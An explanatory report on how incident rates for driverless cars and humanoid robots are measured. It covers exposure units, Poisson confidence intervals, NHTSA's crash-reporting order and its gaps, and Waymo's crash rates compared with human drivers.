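# Safety incident rates of self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots in open and confined settings

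## What an incident rate measures

Self-driving cars and humanoid robots are both embodied AI systems, which are machines that sense their surroundings and move through them under the control of AI software. The usual measure of their safety in service is the incident rate, which is the number of incidents of a defined kind divided by the exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation in which an incident could have happened, in miles, hours or years. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, publishes its crashes and the miles behind them, 271.3 million without a human driver through June 2026. Makers of humanoid robots, machines built roughly to the human shape, generally publish neither their incidents nor their hours, so the public cannot calculate a rate for most humanoids.

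### Places, conditions and levels of automation

An open environment is one where the operator does not control who or what enters, such as a city street, where a child can run out from between parked cars. In a confined environment, such as a fenced factory cell with a robot arm, the operator controls access, layout and traffic. A shopping mall is open even though it has walls, because shoppers come and go as they like.

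The vocabulary for road vehicles is more exact. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the operational design domain as the conditions (roads, speeds, weather and hours) for which a manufacturer designs a driving system. One example in the standard is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution center 30 miles away, only in daylight and on prescribed roads. The truck's domain is narrow, but its environment is still open for most of the trip because other people drive on those roads too.

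The standard also sorts driving automation into six levels, three of which matter for most crash statistics. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays responsible, as with Ford's BlueCruise. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request, for example when a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene where emergency crews are directing cars off the freeway. At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over. If a part fails or the domain is about to end, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, even when remote staff advise them.

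SAE International's levels of driving automation describe how a vehicle's design divides the driving between human and machine, not how safe the vehicle is or how well either performs. For example, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A crash rate for a Level 2 system therefore measures the human and the machine together, so it is not directly comparable with a Level 4 rate. The levels apply only to road vehicles, so humanoid robots do not have one.

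Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system and those it encounters in use. Unannounced roadworks are one example. In a case from the SAE standard, a Level 4 vehicle encounters them, cannot find a way around, and continues only after a remote human supplies a new path. The vehicle is inside its operational design domain the whole time. The domain is a written description, and a street can match it while looking unlike anything in the training data. Shift also varies in degree. In another of the standard's examples, a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines continues through a short gap in them by using its map and following the car ahead, but hands over to the human when a longer gap follows.

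### How the choice of event and unit changes a ranking

Two hypothetical fleets each work 200,000 hours in a year. The first has 40 shuttles that run 5,000 hours each at an average of 10 miles per hour, for a total of 2 million miles. The second has 200 taxis that run 1,000 hours each at an average of 30 miles per hour, for a total of 6 million miles.

| Event | Shuttles, count | Taxis, count | Shuttles, per million miles | Taxis, per million miles |
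|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | 60 | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| Police-reportable crash | 12 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Any injury | 4 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Serious injury | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the same year of driving, the ranking of the two fleets depends on which incidents are counted. The taxis look a third safer than the shuttles on contacts, but the fleets are level on crashes serious enough for a police report. The shuttles look safer on injuries and the taxis on serious injuries, while deaths give no ranking.

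The unit matters as much. The taxis have fewer contacts per mile than the shuttles but twice as many per hour, since both fleets worked the same number of hours and the taxis had twice as many contacts. Per vehicle-year, the taxis again have fewer, with 0.6 contacts for each taxi and 1.5 for each shuttle, because a taxi that is parked most of the year has little chance to hit anything. The rate per mile is probably more useful to someone crossing town, and the rate per hour to someone who works beside the machine all day. Miles are almost meaningless for a humanoid robot at a workbench. Robot-years (one robot in service for one year) are often easier to find than hours, but a robot taken out of storage for two exhibitions adds as much to that denominator as one that works double shifts.

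The definition of an incident greatly affects the measured rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, examined crash reports that driverless car companies filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were ones that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. Dividing all 736 by miles driven and comparing the result with police statistics for human drivers would have overstated the driverless cars' relative crash rate more than fourfold, before any correction for crashes that humans fail to report.

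A crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. A driverless fleet counts its own vehicles and miles, so its rate is crashed vehicles per mile. Comparing that with a human rate of crashes per mile makes the fleet look about twice as bad as it is. Waymo gives the US totals for 2022 as 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

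Inverting a rate to give miles per crash is also misleading, because equal gains in miles per crash can correspond to different reductions in the crash rate. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 50%, but an increase of the same size from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by 25%.

### How much of a count is chance

Had the invented taxis driven the same 6 million miles again, they would hardly have had exactly three serious injuries a second time. The standard model for such variation is the Poisson distribution. It applies to events that are individually improbable, have many opportunities to happen and occur independently of one another. If the expected count is μ, the probability of observing exactly y events is

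P(y) = e^(−μ) × μ^y / y!

where y! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to y, and 0! is 1. The classic illustration, which Hanley's *The Poisson Distribution* (2003) takes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, concerns soldiers killed by horse kicks. Ten army corps over twenty years give 200 corps-years, with 122 deaths, so μ is 0.61 per corps-year. The formula then predicts 108.7 corps-years without a death and 66.3 with exactly one. The records contain 109 and 65.

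The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. A count expected to be 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%, while a count expected to be 4 varies by about 2, or 50%.

The Poisson model does not always fit accident counts. Hanley gives the example of 708 bus drivers in Northern Ireland who had 1,623 accidents over three years, an average of 2.29 each. The model predicts that about 72 drivers would have no accident, but 117 had none, and more drivers than predicted had five or more. Some drivers were evidently more accident-prone than others, or drove harder routes. A fleet's total can still fit the model despite such differences, because a sum of independent Poisson counts with different rates is also a Poisson count. The total does not fit if the events depend on each other. Deaths in plane crashes vary from year to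 year far more than the model allows, because one crash kills many people at once, while the number of crashes fits better. Counting crashes in which someone was hurt is therefore sounder than counting the people hurt. A software fault shared by every vehicle in a fleet could also cause incidents to cluster, and an interval from the Poisson formula would then be too narrow.

That interval is the range of expected counts reasonably compatible with the observed one. For x observed events, the exact 95% interval runs from the μ at which x or more events would have a 2.5% chance to the μ at which x or fewer would. Patil and Kulkarni, who compare nineteen ways of computing such limits, credit this one to Garwood in 1936. Its limits come from the chi-square distribution, a standard statistical table:

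lower limit = ½ χ²(0.025; 2x)  upper limit = ½ χ²(0.975; 2x + 2)

The first number in each bracket is the cumulative probability, and the second is the degrees of freedom. The lower limit for zero events is zero. *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists the intervals for small counts: 0.03 to 5.57 for one event, 0.62 to 8.77 for three, and 2.20 to 13.06 for six. The method is conservative, since its true coverage always exceeds 95%.

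Dividing the limits on a count by the exposure gives limits on the rate. The shuttles had two serious injuries in 2 million miles, which gives a range of 0.12 to 3.6 per million miles. The taxis had three in 6 million miles, which gives 0.10 to 1.5. The taxis' observed rate is half the shuttles', but the difference could easily be due to chance.

With zero events the arithmetic gets very simple. The chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), and this equals 5% when μ is almost exactly 3. So if nothing has happened in n miles, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report a run of operations without complications: 300 clean operations still allow a complication rate of 1%. (The exact interval above puts the upper limit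 for zero events at 3.69 and not 3, because it reserves half of its 5% error for the lower end. The rule of three spends all of it on the upper end.)

The hypothetical taxis drove 6 million miles without a death, so the upper limit on their death rate is 0.5 per million miles, or 50 per 100 million. The rate for all US drivers is roughly one per 100 million miles. The taxis' record therefore doesn't rule out a death rate more than forty times that of ordinary traffic.

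*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone reading a report of zero events to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same checks apply to machines. If a company mentions no injuries and doesn't give the hours of operation, readers can't calculate an upper limit on the injury rate.

### The 275 million miles

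*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to whether companies could prove their cars safe by test-driving them, a question regulators were then asking. Google's fleet then had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015, with 11 crashes.

Their benchmark was the US death rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F, which makes F = 0.0000000109. A car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark gets through n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than that, the probability must fall to 5%:

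(1 − F)^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

This figure comes from solving the rule of three for n, the number of miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required mileage also depends on the benchmark fatality rate. Later RAND testimony put the 2015 rate at 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 267 million miles.

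The test for deaths takes so many miles because deaths are rare and the required distance is inversely proportional to the rate. Kalra and Paddock counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about seventy times the number of deaths, so the test for injuries takes about one seventieth of the distance, or 3.9 million miles. The test for reported crashes, which occur 190 times per 100 million miles, takes 1.6 million miles.

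The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 95% upper limit on the expected number of deaths is 4.74 after one death, compared with 3 after none. Meeting the requirement shows only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Measuring its death rate to within 20% takes (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations for 95% confidence. Showing that the fleet is 20% better than human drivers takes even more miles.

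| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, given no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the fleet really is 20% better and requires an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller advantages take many more miles to establish, and a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion. A fleet with far fewer injuries than human drivers can demonstrate that advantage over a mileage too small to establish a slight improvement.

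Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test driving them before selling them. That was right for the test fleets of 2016, but they did not consider that a company might carry paying passengers for years and count the miles afterwards. Waymo's total has now nearly reached the best-known mileage figure from their paper. The company still considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries.

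### A low average with a dangerous corner

All these calculations treat a fleet as having one rate. In practice it has a different rate in each set of conditions, and the published figure is an average weighted by exposure. With two conditions,

overall rate = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of miles and r₁ and r₂ the rates.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driverless fleet drives 99% of its miles on ordinary streets, with 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and 1% in roadworks, with 10 per million. Its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.6. Suppose human drivers with the same mix of miles have 2 injury crashes per million miles on ordinary streets and 2.5 in roadworks, or about 2.0 overall. The fleet's overall rate is 70% lower than the human rate, but its rate in roadworks is four times as high. A company that published only the overall rate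 would be telling the truth, but readers could not see the higher risk in roadworks.

The average can also change while the software stays the same. If the fleet moves to a district where roadworks make up 20% of the miles, its overall rate rises to 2.4, while human drivers there would have a rate of 2.1. Hanley therefore warns that when rates differ widely between categories, an overall rate may make little sense unless the mix of categories is clear.

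Driving more miles improves the estimate for a rare condition slowly, because only the miles driven in that condition count. In 10 million miles, this fleet would drive 100,000 miles through roadworks and could expect one injury crash there. The chance of having none is e^(−1), or 37%. If the fleet had none, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be 30 injury crashes per million miles in roadworks, twelve times the human rate, even though the fleet's overall record would look excellent.

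An operator can try to keep a machine out of bad conditions by setting an operational design domain, a written specification of the conditions in which it is meant to operate. The average incident rate then does not measure risk in the excluded conditions. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own figures nor the human ones include snow. For snow, n is close to zero, so 3/n sets no useful upper limit on the incident rate.

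## Who must report an incident, and what the records leave out

A crash counts toward an incident rate only if someone reports it. In the United States, the company usually reports automated vehicle crashes, under a federal order called the Standing General Order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, first issued the order in June 2021 to help it find defects early. Outsiders now also use the reports to compare companies, although NHTSA did not design them for that.

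### From a crash to a report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It requires reports only from the companies it names, which make vehicles or driving systems or operate automated fleets. There were 106 of them in 2026. Car owners and dealers do not have to report.

A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it. A signal from the vehicle, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story counts as notice. The company must report even if it has not checked the allegation.

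The order defines a crash as physical contact between a vehicle and another road user or property, with actual or alleged damage, injury or death. It covers only publicly accessible roads. The company's vehicle counts as involved even if it touches nothing, for example when its sudden braking makes one car behind it hit another.

The driving system must also have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A failed attempt to switch it on counts too. If a driver turns off lane-keeping and hits a cyclist 20 seconds later, the manufacturer has to report the crash, even though the human was steering. The 30-second window includes some crashes that the software had no part in, but a narrow one would miss cases where the system shut off just before impact or the driver wrongly believed it was still on.

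A company has five calendar days to report a crash if anyone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment, if an air bag deploys in any vehicle, or if a vehicle hits a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For Level 2 driver assistance, companies don't have to report any other crashes. For automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5, including test cars with a safety driver), the five-day deadline also applies when a vehicle has to be towed.

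Companies must also report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems each month, by the 15th of the following month. These reports cover crashes with more than $1,000 of expected property damage. A crash with less damage must be reported only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, the operator of a driverless taxi must report $50 of damage caused by backing into a post, but nobody has to report $600 of damage caused by a driver bumping the taxi while it is waiting at a red light.

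Late, incomplete or false reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What the third amendment changed

| Outcome of the crash | Levels 3–5, before June 16, 2025 | Levels 3–5, since | Level 2, before | Level 2, since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | 5 days | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | 5 days |
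| Air bag deployment | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | No report |
| Lesser property damage | Monthly, every crash | Monthly, above $1,000 or if the vehicle was alone or did the striking | No report | No report |

The amendment also ended the monthly filings in which companies confirmed they had nothing to report, and most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* say the agency extended the deadline because the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call through weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days.

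Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organization, objected when NHTSA dropped Level 2 tow-away crashes from the reporting requirement. It argued in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that NHTSA should have tackled companies' underreporting instead of narrowing the program. Under the new rule, a company doesn't have to report a crash in which a car on driver assistance leaves the road and wrecks its front axle on a curb, provided that no air bag opens and nobody needs hospital treatment.

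Under these changes, the operator of a driverless fleet that drove exactly as before would have filed fewer reports after June 2025, because many small bumps from behind no longer have to be reported. Anyone comparing the two periods has to apply the narrower definition to both.

### Companies report only what they learn

Operators of driverless fleets usually learn of crashes within moments, because the cars carry many sensors and send data back. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some send little or no data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that a manufacturer with good data may therefore report more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them.

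NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for Level 2, even though Level 2 systems are on millions of cars and driverless fleets are tiny by comparison. Stricter reporting criteria for driverless cars explain part of the gap, and differences in whether companies learn of crashes probably explain much of the rest.

Tesla shows the same effect within Level 2. By December 2024 it accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Tesla had more such cars on the road than its competitors and collected more crash data in real time.

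A manufacturer can also be slow to learn of a crash involving its own system. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not set up that program to transmit crash information. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later, when investigators called.

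Consumer Reports wants every company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to identify and report crashes. NHTSA replied that "notice" already includes information from any source and in any form. That doesn't answer the objection, because although the definition covers everything that reaches a company, it doesn't require the company to look for crashes.

### No mileage, and narratives that companies can withhold

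The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone. People can calculate Waymo's rates only because the company publishes its mileage.

Some commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to add total mileage to the reports companies must file under its order. The agency declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because the order is an early-warning tool, not a program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It also argued that reporting mileage would add to companies' burden and that investigators can request the figure when they need it. The burden argument has some force for a carmaker that can't see when its customers use driver assistance, but it is weak for a robotaxi operator, which surely knows how far its own cars have driven.

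Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA withholds them while its chief counsel considers the request. The public can still see details such as the month, the vehicle model, the type of road and what the vehicle hit.

Readers can learn who did what in a crash only from the report's narrative. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or an air bag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Outsiders can't do this kind of review when a company withholds the narratives, as Tesla often has.

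The harm is less obvious if companies withhold information about the operational design domain, the conditions a system was built for. Outsiders then cannot tell whether crashes cluster at the edges of those conditions or happen well within them.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

A readable report can still mislead. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

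Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger service, fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million under a consent order. Cruise also admitted that year to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

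The crash count was correct throughout. With or without the dragging, the federal data would show one crash with one injured pedestrian and the same incident rate for Cruise. But the reports concealed that the software failed after the impact, which was the most important fact for anyone deciding whether the cars should stay on the road.

In 2026, some commenters proposed that someone other than the reporting company verify incident reports. NHTSA rejected the idea because verification would delay the reports. It does compare filings with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints, and it sometimes opens its own investigations.

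### The fight over the 2026 extension

The order is set to run until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect the information, and companies don't have to respond without a valid approval number. NHTSA's last three-year approval dated from March 2023. The agency opened the renewal on March 4, 2026, received fourteen comments, and announced in late May that it would request three more years with the order unchanged.

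Most commenters supported the extension. The main opponent, the carmakers' trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objected to continuing the order in its current form. It wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, arguing that the driver remains responsible and that the agency has other sources of complaints. Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025, and the alliance argued that a program covering most new cars should go through formal rulemaking, where the public can comment on the text. It also wanted to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds and exempt driverless crashes with less than $1,000 of damage.

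NHTSA estimates two hours of work for each report filed, but companies must also screen the crashes that turn out not to qualify. Carmakers already send NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year under an older program, and any of them might involve a car with Level 2 driver assistance engaged.

NHTSA kept the reporting requirement for Level 2 systems because those reports had informed numerous investigations. It kept the 30-second window because it allows for the handover between system and driver, and because changing it would make trends hard to compare.

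The alliance also complained that the data has little analytical value without the number of vehicles or their mileage. That criticism is fair, and NHTSA says much the same on its website. But the alliance did not include mileage reporting in its list of recommended changes.

The order was still producing public data in November 2026, when *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) drew on new federal filings. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The law firm Honigman, in *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, expected a proposal in November 2025, but in May 2026 NHTSA was still describing the rule as planned.

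### Other records, and the humanoid that hits a visitor

Several other records cover part of what the federal order leaves out. California's DMV collects collision reports from companies that test automated vehicles in the state. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) collects reports of severe injuries at work. In Western Australia, where mining companies run large fleets of driverless trucks, mine operators must notify the state's safety regulator of serious incidents.

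The alliance took its five-second proposal from UN Regulation 171, an international rule for driver assistance that the alliance describes as the European Union's standard. The regulation requires a manufacturer that learns of any safety-critical occurrence to notify the authority that approved the vehicle "as soon as practical". If a driver took back control ten seconds before a crash, the crash could be reportable in the United States but not under the UN rule.

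The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor. It builds entries from news articles, and software writes the summaries.

| Record | What triggers an entry | Who reports | Exposure recorded? | Would it include a humanoid robot hitting a visitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Road crash that meets the criteria above | Named manufacturers and operators | No | No |
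| California DMV collision reports (rules as of 2025) | Test-vehicle collision with any damage, injury or death; 10 days | Company with a testing permit | Test miles, in a separate annual report | No |
| OSHA severe injury reports | Work-related death (8 hours); hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye (24 hours) | Employer | No | Only if the visitor is an employee at work |
| Western Australian mine notices | Death, serious injury or dangerous incident | Mine operator | Not in the notice | Only at a mine, and only if serious |
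| UN Regulation 171 | Safety-critical occurrence with driver assistance on in the last 5 seconds | Vehicle manufacturer | Not in the notice | No |
| OECD incidents monitor | News coverage | Nobody; the monitor gathers articles | No | Yes, if the press covers it |

If a humanoid robot knocks over a shopper in a mall, the OECD monitor is the only one of these records likely to include it. It would do so only if the incident made the news, so a bruise that nobody films will probably not appear in any public record.

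News-based entries are also hard to count because one entry can cover many incidents. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) is a single entry that includes injuries to test drivers, disruption of emergency services and a fatal collision. Several articles about one robot's spectacular fall could presumably also produce more than one entry. A rate based on the number of entries would therefore measure press attention.

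### Injuries without a crash

Crash data can miss injuries like those of the test drivers in that OECD entry. In late summer 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch published findings from OSHA data on test drivers for Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox. Sudden braking and swerving had injured them, mostly causing sprains, back pain and whiplash. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports a total of at least 24 injuries over 2024 and 2025.

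According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, eleven of the 2025 injuries came from Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no apparent reason. Searching the OSHA data only for Waymo's name could easily miss these cases, because Transdev is the employer.

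Under the Standing General Order, an event is a crash only if the car touches something or causes a collision between others. A $50 scratch on a post therefore requires a report to NHTSA, but an injury that keeps someone off work for five months does not if there was no such contact or collision.

OSHA's severe injury reports would also miss most of these cases, since whiplash rarely leads to a hospital admission. TechCrunch's data more likely came from the injury logs that many larger employers submit each year. Those employers also submit the total hours their employees worked, but that total covers everyone at a site, including people who never ride in a test car. Passengers are not employees, so the logs would not include a passenger with the same injury.

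The cause appears to be false alarms. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, test cars often braked for debris that wasn't there, and Zoox contractors also described software shutdowns that stopped the car abruptly. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the hard braking was still happening in July 2026.

These findings don't give an injury rate for robotaxi passengers, because test cars may run unfinished software and their drivers spend whole shifts in them. But the findings show that a fleet can injure people repeatedly without adding any crashes to the federal data.

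### Which way each gap pushes the comparison

Companies report driverless-car crashes more fully than human drivers report their own, which makes driverless cars look worse in comparisons. Waymo calculates that 43% of the collisions it has reported under the order changed its vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such minor collisions, and Waymo considers it impossible to estimate with confidence how often they have them. IIHS therefore removed most company-reported crashes before comparing Waymo with human drivers.

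Incident reports can also overstate severity, because companies must report allegations. The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind* describes a Los Angeles freeway crash in May 2024. Waymo's federal report lists the highest injury severity as "Serious", while the highway patrol described the injuries as mild to moderate.

Crashes involving Level 2 systems, by contrast, are undercounted. Manufacturers never hear about some of them, and since June 2025 have not had to report those that result only in a tow. This undercount adds to the bias against driverless cars in comparisons of raw federal counts, which also don't adjust for mileage.

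The records leave out events that involve no crash, which makes driverless fleets look better. Besides the braking injuries, these events include near misses, which NHTSA declined to collect in 2026 because of the burden, and emergency calls made when a passenger falls asleep and does not respond. Robotaxi companies publish no statistics on such calls. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* gives only a second-hand figure from officials in Austin, who put the number of such incidents in San Francisco at 250 in 2025.

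Human drivers also injure passengers by braking too hard, and those injuries go unrecorded too, so these omissions favor driverless cars only if they cause such injuries more often per mile than humans do. That is plausible for the test fleets, because they brake for objects that don't exist. But the size of any distortion is hard to estimate without a comparable figure for human drivers or the mileage over which the 24 injuries occurred.

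## Crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars against human drivers

Waymo's fleet has the best-documented crash rate of any driverless cars on public roads. Waymo's latest release (2026), dated September 24, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) through June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. IIHS studied an earlier 50 million miles with its own method and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police.

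### Rates in five cities

Waymo counts crashed vehicles per million miles, regardless of fault. In each pair below, the first figure is for Waymo's cars and the second is for human drivers.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Any injury | Airbag deployment | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.29 / 1.61 | 0.01 / 0.21 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.30 / 1.32 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
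| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.32 / 1.93 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.28 / 1.23 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 2.32 | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.23 / 2.77 | 0.00 / 0.22 |

Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction, which is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, therefore depends mostly on the human rate. Explaining the difference between cities requires examining how Waymo estimates that rate.

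Chance explains little of the overall injury result. The rate of 0.67 is based on about 183 injury crashes, and the 95% interval for that count gives a rate between 0.58 and 0.78. Serious injuries are much rarer. Waymo's percentages imply three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and the Poisson interval for three events gives a reduction between 85% and 99%. Atlanta has had none, but human drivers there would have had only about two, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none 15% of the time. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms it, so late reports could add to the three.

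The reductions have barely changed as the fleet has grown. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92% for serious injuries, 83% for airbag deployments and 82% for any injury. In the June update by Waymo (2026), at 220 million miles, the corresponding figures were 94%, 82% and 82%. Each release includes all the earlier miles, so a recent worsening would show up slowly. Subtracting the June totals from the September totals gives a rough injury reduction of 80% to 85% for the newest 50 million miles alone.

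Raw crash counts are a less reliable measure of the trend. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Part of that drop must come from the narrower federal reporting rules of June 2025.

### Intersections and rear-end crashes

Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type and compares each count with the number it expects of human drivers over the same miles.

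| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier impact | 55 | 23 | −59% |
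| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | −85% |

A car that stops at red lights, yields when it should and stays on the road avoids nearly all single-vehicle crashes and most crashes at intersections. It can do much less about a driver who comes up behind it too fast. Front-to-rear crashes are 17% of the human total but nearly half of Waymo's. Excluding them, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 89%.

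The 48% figure is close to what we would expect from arithmetic. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that gets struck, so human drivers as a group are in each role equally often. A car that never ran into anybody, but got hit from behind as often as other cars, would have half the usual number of rear-end crashes.

Two other analyses confirm that Waymo's cars seldom run into the car ahead. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS result, found two crashes in which a driverless Waymo hit the car ahead and 13 in which another car hit the Waymo from behind. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, although the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a method that needs no mileage data. It assumes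 that cars get hit from behind roughly in proportion to how much they drive, so dividing the number of times they hit the car ahead by the number of times they were hit from behind gives their relative tendency to hit others. Among the more severe crashes, this ratio was 1 for human drivers and 0.121 for driverless cars, which means driverless cars hit the car ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind.

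It is harder to tell whether driverless cars help cause some of these crashes by braking unexpectedly. If they do, Jang's ratio is too low. Jang found that the driverless car was standing still in 52% of rear-end crashes, a smaller share than the 65% for human-driven cars. But this doesn't rule out unexpected braking, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving.

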